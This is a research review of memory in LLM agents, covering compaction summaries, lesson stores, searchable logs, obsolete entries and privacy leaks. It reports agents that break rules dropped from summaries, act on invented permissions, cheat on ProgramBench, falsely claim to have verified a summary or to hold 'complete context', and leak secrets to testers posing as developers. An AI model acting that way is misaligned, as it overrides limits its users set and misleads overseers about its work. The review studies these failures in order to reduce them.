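The context length that triggered compaction made no clear difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the earliest trigger and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. No other compaction method clearly beat an ordinary summary. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to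 0.43, while Opus 4.6's stayed about the same. The study covers only a few tasks per benchmark, so it could have missed small effects.

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only once, in the user's first message. The summary replaces that message, so a rule left out of one summary is also missing from later ones, as in other rewritten memories. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

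Across all compactions, summaries by Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also compacted far more often, so they wrote most of the late summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore come from the changing mix of models rather than steady loss within each run.

### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

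In a separate part of the study, Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions of people working with Claude Code and had a model list the constraints still in force before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of the 269 constraints. A second judge from a different company put the figure at 75.5%.

Summaries dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch this file". They dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build.

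The summarising model probably accounts for most of the gap between the 17% and 81% averages. On ProgramBench, where every model had the same rules and prompt, Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules, GPT-5.4's kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. Most of Wang and colleagues' methods used small open models or no summarising model, while the real sessions ran on Claude Code.

The mix of constraint types explains less. Feature requirements made up 36% of the constraints in the real sessions, and a summary can hardly describe the work without mentioning them. Excluding them from the calculation lowers the overall survival rate only from 81% to about 74%, and even process instructions and scope exclusions survived nearly two-thirds of the time.

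The tests also differed in difficulty. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints that often had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a ban on digits in a history about coding, and stated them only once, at the start. Real users' constraints relate to the task at hand and may come up again. Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to state the constraint, while Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted one that clearly implied it.

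Instructions can be lost even when they are relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real GitHub issues, using records of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. The compaction methods were the same weak ones as before, which again suggests that the model is the cause.

### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

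Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". Each scenario stated the rule, added enough routine work to trigger compaction, and then asked for the forbidden action. No model broke a rule with the full history, but the violation rate rose to 30% after compaction. In 81 compacted sessions examined more closely, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had dropped.

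Violations rose by 50 points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they can follow them without a reminder, but they couldn't know from training that this traveller never flies.

The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM's summaries. These rates come from only 15 sessions each, but the differences are large.

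Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between dropping a rule and breaking it in less contrived work. On ProgramBench, agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and in 0.3% where the summary had kept it. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the preserved ones. Either difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with Chen's, because Chen always asked for the forbidden action, whereas half of the dropped constraints in the coding sessions never became relevant again. Compaction can't explain most of Opus 4.6's cheating on ProgramBench, since 10 of its 12 offending runs broke a rule before the first summary.

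Summaries can distort instructions as well as omit them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that two small open models, when summarising, invented a restriction 1.2% and 2.4% of the time and a permission 0.1% and 1.3% of the time. In one case, a colleague approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary recorded only the approval. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs.

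### What an agent can recover from its files

After compaction, an agent can learn a lot about its task from a half-built program by listing the files, reading the code and running the tests to see what still fails. It can't recover a ban on internet access this way, because a folder with no downloaded code looks the same whether the user forbade downloads or the agent hadn't needed any. Similarly, if the travel assistant finds a train ticket in the booking system, it can infer the destination but not that the traveller forbids flights. Even an agent with a searchable log of the conversation has little reason to look for a rule it doesn't know exists.

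Whether an instruction is lost depends on where it is stored, and a prohibition is safe if the software reloads it automatically. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when a company rule was in the system message. It raised violations by 50 points when the same rules were in the user's messages, and by 45 points when they were in a memory entry inside the conversation. Claude Code users can get similar protection by putting a lasting rule in the project's main CLAUDE.md file.

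An agent can also lose a plan it hasn't yet acted on. Woolford and Suzuki studied a coding session in which an agent had chosen a solution in its private reasoning but hadn't yet built it. They restarted the session repeatedly from the moment before compaction. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 after Pi's default summary. In most of the runs where it abandoned the plan, the agent wrongly concluded that the plan was impossible. This is a single case, chosen because the original session had gone wrong, but it shows that compaction can lose a decision even when all the files remain intact.

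Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because most set a fixed goal at the start, involve no further instructions from a user and let the agent save its work to disk. The score measures the finished product, which is what an agent can best reconstruct. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 maintained their scores through repeated compactions even though their summaries lost rules.

The researchers also rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many times the agent had compacted. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a rule, and there were few violations, so these results don't prove that compaction caused the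 fall. A fairer test would have users add and change instructions during the work, with no copy of those instructions in the agent's files.

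## Can an agent keep both forms and check one against the other?

An agent can keep both short lessons and the original records, and it makes fewer mistakes when each lesson links to its source. In the main test of this design, the links and the instructions for using them added 3.2 points to the average score. But a saved record helps only if the agent opens it at the right moment, and agents often don't.

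An's combined store was no more accurate than raw chunks alone, so putting both forms in one store isn't enough to improve accuracy. In the more successful designs, the agent reads the short version first and opens the original only when it needs to.

### Lessons with links to their sources

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe a system called WikiTrace, which prepares its memory in four steps:

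1. An agent attempts 38 to 54 practice tasks on each benchmark without any memory. The software saves every run unchanged, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations at each turn.
2. A model reads each run, along with its result (success or failure), and writes a diagnosis of why it turned out that way.
3. From the same run, the model writes up to three lessons. Each one gives an instruction, the conditions under which it applies, and the run it came from.
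4. The software links every lesson to its diagnosis and its raw run. It never merges or edits lessons, so some of them contradict each other.

The diagnosis can be wrong because a run has many actions but only one result, so the model has to guess which actions mattered. If it guesses wrong, it draws the wrong lesson.

On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons at once, with a list of the three most similar past runs. It can open the diagnoses and raw runs as ordinary files. It is instructed to do so whenever an action fails, and also when a lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson.

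Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of test tasks from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, AppWorld, the Minecraft crafting benchmark PlanCraft, and the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench. They compared it with a version that had the same lessons but no source files and no instructions to check them.

| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 |
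| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons alone | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace's lessons with sources | 90.2 |

The lessons alone accounted for 7.5 of the 10.7 points gained over no memory, and adding the sources accounted for the other 3.2. About half of those 3.2 points came from PlanCraft, where scores also varied most between trials. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the sources added 1.8 points across PlanCraft and ScienceWorld. Including the sources cost 17% more per task than using the lessons alone.

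### Gains, regressions and chance

An average can hide the tasks that memory spoils, so Lee and colleagues report two rates. Let $B_i = 1$ if the agent solved task $i$ in at least two of three runs without memory, and let $M_{i,t} = 1$ if it solved the task with memory in trial $t$. Then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1).$$

An agent's results vary from run to run, so some regressions happen by chance. To measure how many, the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory. It failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. A memory system with a regression rate of 9.7% thus causes no more regressions than rerunning the agent without memory, and a lower rate means memory has made the agent steadier.

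WikiTrace's regression rate was 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for its lessons alone. Only WikiTrace's rate was clearly below the rerun rate after allowing for sampling error. Its gain was 35 points above the rerun baseline, compared with 27 for the lessons alone and 7 to 14 for the older systems.

Without memory, the agent usually solved 649 of the 821 test tasks and usually failed the other 172. With the lessons alone, in an average trial, it solved 98 of those 172 but failed 39 of the 649. With the sources added, it solved about 113 and failed 26. Nearly half of the improvement from the sources therefore came from failing fewer of the tasks that the agent usually solved without memory.

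### How memory caused failures

To find out why memory can make an agent fail, the researchers collected 355 failures from five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A judging model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first turn where they differed in a way that mattered, and looked for a memory entry that had caused the difference.

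| Cause of the failure | All five systems | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The entry was sound but didn't apply to this task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misread or misapplied a sound entry | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent followed a sound entry when memory held a better one | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| **Total** | 355 | 62 | 46 |

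In 52% of the failures, the agent went wrong by following a memory entry. In ALFWorld, for example, some chores require examining an object under a lamp. One of ExpeL's lessons was that such a chore ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. In a run that the lesson was drawn from, the lamp was on beside a pencil by turn 4, but the chore ended only when the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. An agent that trusted the lesson turned on a lamp beside a vase, declared the chore done and failed. The run contained the evidence against the lesson, but ExpeL doesn't show the agent that run.

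When the agent had the raw runs as well as the lessons, failures from wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. Failures from misreading a lesson or overlooking a better one did not fall (12 with lessons alone, 15 with the runs added). This is plausible because an agent can use a raw run to discover that a lesson is false or too broad, but not that it has misunderstood a true one. However, the counts are small, and the judge could see only the reasons the agent wrote down.

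### Reading the source or doubting the lesson

Source access may not account for the whole improvement, although Lee and colleagues attribute all of it to that. In their own analysis of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, WikiTrace beat the lessons-only version even in runs where the agent opened no source, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the benchmark and difficulty. The agent also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. When it did open a source, WikiTrace's lead was only 1.6 to 4.7 points larger.

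The instructions to check lessons may therefore have made the agent more selective, whether or not it opened a source. Testing the same warnings without the files would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of reading. The agent also chose when to open a source, and did so in 44% of runs on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones, so the runs in which it opened one aren't directly comparable with the runs in which it didn't.

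Opening a source helped most after something had gone wrong. In 36% of cases, the agent opened a source after a failed attempt, an unexpected observation or a doubt about a lesson, and these runs led the lessons-only version by 10.4 points. When nothing had gone wrong, the lead was 3.7 points. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent looked for one specific fact, such as the format of a command, after a failed attempt. In 43% of the runs where the agent opened a source, it changed its plan because of what it read.

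Links to the source runs can help when lessons come from failures. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failures alone led to better scores than lessons from successes alone, but they also caused more regressions. With access to the sources, the regression rate for failure-based lessons fell from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft and from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. In one PlanCraft case, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task.

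WikiTrace shows the agent every lesson at the start, which avoids the serious difficulty of finding the right one. An agent with thousands of lessons would have to search for it before checking anything.

### A summary with a searchable log

GREPMEM, the system in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, keeps only a summary and a log of the full history, without lessons or links. The summary is followed by a one-line note that the model can search the log. A search returns either the number of matches or the matching lines, each with the turn it came from, up to ten per page by default.

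Yang, Shi and Zhao trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to use this system and several others, all with a context window of 32,768 tokens. One of the others kept only the summaries. Another was based on MemGPT, an earlier design in which the model manages a notepad, an archive and a searchable message history.

The systems were tested on five tasks. In two, the model knew the questions before it saw the material, so it could decide what to keep. In the other three, the questions came afterwards.

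| Task | Questions | Summary only | MemGPT | GREPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on three questions at once (BCP-Multi) | Before | 38.1% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| Another agent's run, in a searchable file (AMA-Bench) | Before | 45.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Another agent's run, read in pieces (AMA-Bench) | After | 45.2% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Looking up exact values (ContextBench) | After | 13.9% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
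| Finding and counting log entries (ContextBench) | After | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |

The researchers conclude that omitted details matter more for summaries than the timing of the question. Among the three tasks where questions came last, the log added more than 80 points on the two ContextBench tasks but only 0.9 on AMA-Bench. If late questions were the main problem, it should have helped on all three. Many AMA-Bench questions are about causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. ContextBench asks for one exact value or entry from up to 968,000 tokens, and a summary can't hold them all. These results agree with the theory, in which early compression does the most harm when the possible questions concern many unrelated facts.

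The 8.8-point lead on BCP-Multi is less secure than the ContextBench gap, which was already very large before training. On BCP-Multi, the summary-only system scored higher before training (45.2%) than GREPMEM (40.9%). Training raised GREPMEM's score to 46.9% and lowered the summary-only system's, so the best result with the log is only 1.7 points above the best result without it.

MemGPT also kept every message, and it looked up exact values almost perfectly, but it answered only half of the questions that involved finding and counting entries. Its search returned whole messages, five at a time, while GREPMEM could count matching lines directly. This difference in search tools probably explains much of the gap between their results.

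Using the log usually required little extra processing. GREPMEM processed 6% more tokens than summaries alone on BCP-Multi and 19% more on ContextBench, where MemGPT needed 3.4 times as many tokens as GREPMEM. The exception was the AMA-Bench task with late questions, where the model searched about 19 times per run and processed 2.3 times as many tokens as with summaries alone, for almost no improvement.

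### A saved copy that didn't help

Salle and colleagues tried a similar backup with much stronger models. Before each compaction, the software wrote the full message history to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. This didn't improve scores on PaperBench, ProgramBench or PostTrainBench. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, but with three papers and two runs on each, a fall of that size could be chance.

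One reason is that the agents could already recover most of what they needed from their own files. ContextBench questions, by contrast, ask for a value that is plainly absent from the summary, so the need to search is immediately clear. Most real work falls between these extremes, such as an agent recalling its own decisions.

### Noticing, finding and using

A kept record improves an answer only if the agent notices that it lacks something, finds the right passage and then acts on it:

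$$P(\text{recovery}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{find} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{find})$$

The coding session that Woolford and Suzuki restarted many times, in which compaction removed the private reasoning that held the agent's plan, provides figures for all three. With the researchers' own compaction method, the agent kept all the user's messages and its own visible prose word for word. It also received a notice of what was gone and a tool for searching the full session. In seven of 35 runs it asked the tool about its earlier decisions, in six of those it got the plan back, and in five it carried the plan out:

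$$\frac{7}{35} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} = \frac{5}{35} \approx 14\%$$

Searching and using worked well, but noticing was the weak point. The agent still carried out the plan in 24 of the 35 runs, compared with 13 of 35 after an ordinary summary. In most of the other successful runs, it worked the plan out again from the program's code, using its own earlier sentences as a guide. Text that stayed in view therefore helped more than text the agent had to request. In another 70 runs, the tool could not return the earlier reasoning, and the agent still carried out the plan in 40.

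When the researchers removed the notice about what was gone, the agent made the same number of searches (37), but in fewer runs. None of the searches was about its earlier decisions, compared with eight when the notice was there. It looked only for commands, tool output and earlier findings. The number of successful runs fell from 24 to 20 out of 35, which could be chance.

The agent's written reasoning shows several ways to miss a record that is available:

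- It noticed a gap and guessed. In one run it wrote that the investigation "has been compacted; the conclusion was probably...", although it had a search tool.
- It mistook part of the record for all of it. In another run it recovered its old searches but not the conclusions it had drawn from them, then wrote "Now I have the complete context".
- It searched too late. One agent recovered the plan after it had already committed itself to a different approach, and told the user that the original idea was impossible.
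- It accepted the summary's claim as its own finding. Of the 35 ordinary summaries, 26 stated flatly that the solution couldn't work, and some agents then wrote that they had confirmed this themselves.

Agents did check some claims from the summaries, but almost always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for when an agent doesn't know that a fact is in storage, and notes that such failures tend to be silent.

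An agent following WikiTrace's conditions for opening a source would miss some of these errors too. Suppose the travel assistant's memory contains the fact "Prefers trains to flights", with a link to the message "Trains only, never flights." The fact is detailed enough to act on, contradicts nothing and doesn't come from a failure, so nothing prompts the assistant to open the message. If the only train home is full, the assistant may book a flight. A condition based on the action, such as reading the source before any purchase, would catch this error but require more reading.

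That reading takes time and space. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), looking for files took up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their costs on one set of benchmark runs. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns when files had plain names and were in one folder, but 7 to 16 when files had random identifiers and were in nested folders. Because the agents kept no memory of the layout, 42% of their folder listings repeated one from an earlier session.

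### Folders that agents organise themselves

Many agents now keep their long-term memory as a folder of text files that they write and rearrange. Some designs link these files to their sources. In *Librarian Agents* (2026), a model writes summary files with links to the documents behind them, and it can delete the summaries but never the documents. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) describes compact notes with dates and references to the raw trajectories.

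*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tests agent-organised folders against verbatim copies and searchable chunks, using long conversations and simulated physical tasks. Organising the files roughly halved the resources needed for retrieval when there was a lot of material, but it didn't produce better answers. As the memory grew, the organisation deteriorated with every model except the strongest.

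The best form also depended on the agent using it. A verbatim log of past episodes worked best for a strong agent, but the ranking reversed for a weak one. Only the best set of curated skills still worked well for the weak agent.

*MemoryTax* (2026) reports a similar result for conversation. It compares four memory methods, including Mem0 and reading the full history, with three coding agents that search the raw history using their own tools. Claude Opus 5.5, running in the coding agent Pi, correctly answered every question that had a sound reference answer, for less than half the cost of reading the full history. The test used only one LoCoMo conversation, with 152 questions.

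In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that maintained its own notes consistently beat vector search over the raw chat history on 51 hard problems, even with the strong model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems require organised information, such as a running count, a family tree or the current state of something that keeps changing. A search can miss some relevant messages, and a count is wrong if even one is left out. This doesn't contradict the finding in *MemoryTax*, whose coding agents could search repeatedly and combine the results.

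### A second trace that is not a record

In *Drawing on Memory*, Stern and Nadel (2026) also store two versions of each memory, but neither is the original text. They call the method dual-trace encoding and base it on the finding that people remember words better after drawing them. The agent stores each fact along with a scene it writes about that fact. If a user mentions raising $200 at a bake sale and finishing a charity run in 35 minutes, the scene might be a corkboard with a race number reading "Finished: 35:00" beside a church bulletin with "$200 raised" circled. The figures come from the conversation, but the agent made up the corkboard. Every scene ends with the label "Mnemonic depiction only. Not evidence."

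With both facts and scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 73.7% of 99 LongMemEval questions correctly, compared with 53.5% with facts alone. Adding scenes raised accuracy by 40 percentage points on questions about time, 30 on questions that combine sessions and 25 on questions about changed facts. It made no difference when the answer was in a single session. There were only about 20 questions of each type, but the overall gap is too large to be chance, because the version with scenes was right on 22 of the 24 questions where the two versions differed.

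The reason for the improvement is unclear. Stern and Nadel credit the effort of inventing concrete detail, as when people draw something to remember it. But scenes also add words and clues about timing to each memory, and a longer fact or a short quotation might help just as much. They didn't test either alternative, and they say they can't tell whether the benefit arises when the agent writes a scene or when it reads one.

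A scene is a weaker check on a fact than a raw run is, because the same model writes both the scene and the fact from one reading of the conversation, and a misunderstanding can appear in both. Yet the agent is instructed to answer with high confidence when it finds the pair. In one case, the agent corrected itself about which of two hobby projects came first by treating a scene as evidence, despite the scene's label. The scene placed the other project on a shelf, "partially assembled from a few weeks before".

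### How far this resembles human checking

The closest human equivalent to opening a source is recollection rejection, in which someone who remembers reading "pine" and "oak" denies having read "maple". In both cases, the person or agent uses an exact memory to reject a plausible general one. People sometimes reject a word they did see because they recall a different, related one, and an agent could similarly dismiss a sound lesson after opening a similar run where the lesson didn't apply.

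Otherwise, people and agents check gist against verbatim memory quite differently. In fuzzy-trace theory, the test word itself can bring back the exact trace, without the person looking anything up. An agent has to decide to look at its record, which is the step it most often misses. People also form gist separately from wording, so recalling the words doesn't show how the gist arose. An agent draws its lesson from its record, so checking the record can reveal that the lesson was never justified.

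In the equations for conjoint recognition, a person who recalls the original word always rejects the false one, but agents in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment reached opposite conclusions from the same text. Some read a few lines of code as proof that the planned solution was impossible, while others saw in those lines how to build it. Agents that had stated the idea before they reread the file carried out the plan in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that hadn't. The expectation may not be the cause, since more careful agents may have done both. Still, an agent that already believes its summary when it opens the source may read the source as supporting a mistake in the summary.

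## What should an agent delete or replace?

An agent should usually keep an obsolete entry and mark it as historical, but it should erase every copy of anything it has no right to hold. Before deleting anything else, it needs a reliable way to tell which entries are bad. In experiments, deletion helped when the method for judging entries was accurate and often did harm when it wasn't.

### Four reasons to remove an entry

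A memory entry can be obsolete, wrong, redundant, or something the agent shouldn't store. The agent can delete it, replace it, or keep it and mark it as superseded.

| Reason | Example | Delete | Replace | Mark as superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | "Two nights in Turin", after she cancelled | Prevents a wrong booking but loses the history | "Lyon only" has the same effect | Serves both purposes if the model sees the mark |
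| Wrong | Refund deadline recorded as 24 March | Leaves a gap that the assistant can fill by checking the ticket | Fixes the error if the new value is right | Explains past bad advice but could mislead again |
| Redundant | A third note that she has a dog | Saves space but loses any detail found only there | Merging the notes carries the same risk | Saves no space |
| Should not be held | A passport number she asks it to forget | Works if it reaches every copy | A redaction marker works on the same condition | Fails, because the number stays in the store |

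Deleting entries that seem redundant can lose information, because similar entries aren't always duplicates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes an early version of its system that merged near-duplicates as it stored them. That version scored 62% on questions about project facts and 13% on recall of past dialogue, worse than ordinary retrieval, because merging had removed details needed to answer later questions.

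An obsolete entry, such as the traveller's cancelled plan, can still matter. If she says "Book my hotels" in week 5, the assistant needs the current plan, which has no stop in Turin. If she then asks why a Turin hotel charged her a deposit in week 3, it needs the cancelled plan. Had it deleted that plan, it might tell her the charge was fraud.

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, handle this by storing each value with the interval in which it held. The Turin plan gets the interval from week 2 up to week 4, and a question about time $t'$ retrieves the value for which

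$$\text{start} \le t' < \text{end}.$$

To handle a change that is reported late, a memory system needs to store a second time interval. If a user says on Friday that she cancelled her Turin trip on Tuesday, LEDGER dates the change to Friday. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) records separately when a fact was true and when the system held it. With both records, the assistant could explain that it was still comparing Turin hotels on Thursday because it didn't learn of the cancellation until Friday.

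### Old values beside new ones

Overwriting an entry destroys its history, as Li and colleagues point out, while only adding entries means the system must work out which entry is current. In *TEM*, Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) compared three ways of storing facts that change, using four small open models and 420 questions about invented people.

| What the memory keeps | All questions | Where someone lived before their latest move |
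|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | 30–43% | 0–8% |
| All values in order, unlabelled | 20–75% | 42–82% |
| All values, with old ones labelled "historical" | 76–98% | 97–100% |

Overwriting could hardly have scored higher overall, because only 180 of the questions (43%) were about the present. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. On LoCoMo, the labels made almost no difference, probably because few of its questions depend on a replaced fact.

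Without labels, a model may choose the old value even when it can see the new one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements for each of 74 questions and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When one of those three was the obsolete version instead, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the obsolete value. However, the "updates" were often false (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models may have preferred what they had learned in training.

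*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) avoided that problem by using real changes, such as an athlete's move to a new team. It compared a memory that overwrote old values with one that kept them. Both returned the same top result for all 468 questions, but in the second, old values filled the lower places in the results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when old values were overwritten and 32.7% when they were kept. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. When each statement showed its year, Qwen scored 98.3% with both versions, and GLM's gap shrank to 1.5 points. A trustworthy date can therefore prevent nearly as many errors as deletion, while preserving the history.

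A date or invalid mark on an old fact helps only if it reaches the model. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, the answering model's accuracy in a test on 150 facts rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The way a system presents old versions also matters. In Spencer's *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system that returned them as separate entries answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, compared with 79 for one that described the history in prose.

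### Deciding that an entry is obsolete

People often don't say when a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant shouldn't plan a bicycle commute for him that week.

The benchmark has 400 such cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been superseded, did best of the models tested, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly. When a new message concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as where the user lives, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. It resisted only 30% of requests that assumed the old fact was still true, such as one for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".

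Chao and colleagues also built CUPMem, which does this checking when new information arrives. It looks for older entries that the new information could affect, including entries on other subjects, and marks them as stale or unresolved where necessary. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. But when neither the old fact nor the new one appeared in the request, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43% on the two types of conflict, while Gemini scored 71% and 55%.

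Some of the supposed conflicts are doubtful. In one published example, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heatwave, and the benchmark's expected answer is that the user has moved. But the user could be visiting Arizona. An agent that retired the home address on that evidence would risk losing a fact it still needed.

Deleting a valid fact is usually worse than keeping a stale one. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) gave three models short lists of facts, after removing those labelled as no longer valid. With perfect labels, this raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points compared with an unlabelled list. With the least reliable labels tested, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. A further test with Claude Haiku 4.5 separated the effect of labelling valid facts as stale from that of labelling stale facts as valid.

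| Rate of labelling errors | Change if the errors keep stale facts | Change if the errors drop current facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Wrong labels can mislead the model even if the agent keeps every fact. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.8 points lower when it saw all the facts with the least reliable labels than when it saw them without labels. A developer who can't check the labels is therefore safer leaving them out.

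Murshed found that results also depend on the judge in ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five closest entries whenever a new fact arrives. With GLM-4.6 as the judge, questions about current facts were answered correctly 98.0% of the time. The weaker Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13% of the facts tested, no version remained in the search results.

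### Mistakes that an agent copies

A record can also be wrong from the start. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that retrieve similar past tasks and use them as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, even when that output was wrong. If the agent then stored its new output, the mistake could spread to later tasks.

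The study tested three agents running on GPT-4o-mini: one queried medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Either a lenient or a strict judge decided which attempts to store. The lenient judge was a language model, and the strict one compared each attempt with the correct answer.

| Memory policy | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
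| Fixed set of starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what the lenient judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, deleting records that led to poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Store what the strict judge approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, deleting records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| The same, deleting rarely retrieved records | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
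| The same, with both kinds of deletion | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new. Deleting records that had led to poor results helped all three agents under the strict judge, but under the lenient judge it lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points. A working agent seldom has an answer key, so the strict results show what deletion could achieve with excellent feedback.

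Using both kinds of deletion left the three stores with 248, 323 and 82 records, down from 1,012, 1,178 and 860. These stores were smaller than with either kind alone, so the software evidently removed records that failed either deletion test. The paper's formula multiplies the two tests, which would remove only records that fail both.

A failed attempt is sometimes worth keeping. ReasoningBank became more accurate by turning failures into lessons about what went wrong. Deletion helped Xiong and colleagues' agents, which treated every stored record as an example to imitate. It also helped in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where the agent could remove lessons but not rewrite them.

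### Private details and their copies

When a user asks an agent to forget something, the agent should not keep it, even as history. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study from the software company Workday by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measured how a memory's design affects useful recall and the leaking of secrets. The researchers hid invented codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 500 LongMemEval histories, then tried to make the agent reveal them by asking directly, asking what it remembered about the user, and posing as developers requesting a data dump.

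| Stored form | Useful recall, Gemma 3 12B | Codes revealed, Gemma 3 12B | Useful recall, GPT-4o-mini | Codes revealed, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One-sentence summaries | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Retrieving more text helped both the user and the attacker. As the number of raw passages rose from one to six, Gemma's useful recall rose from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes it revealed rose from 47% to 90%. With summaries, retrieving more made little difference on LongMemEval, but on the longer LoCoMo histories, leaks from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as the agent retrieved more.

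Summarising protected the codes by losing them, and it would lose a booking reference in the same way. It protects a secret much less if a model can paraphrase it. In a stricter check of recall, Gemma remembered facts that could be reworded about equally well in all three forms (44% with raw messages and 43% with summaries), while its recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%. A summary that dropped the traveller's passport number would probably still include her ear operation.

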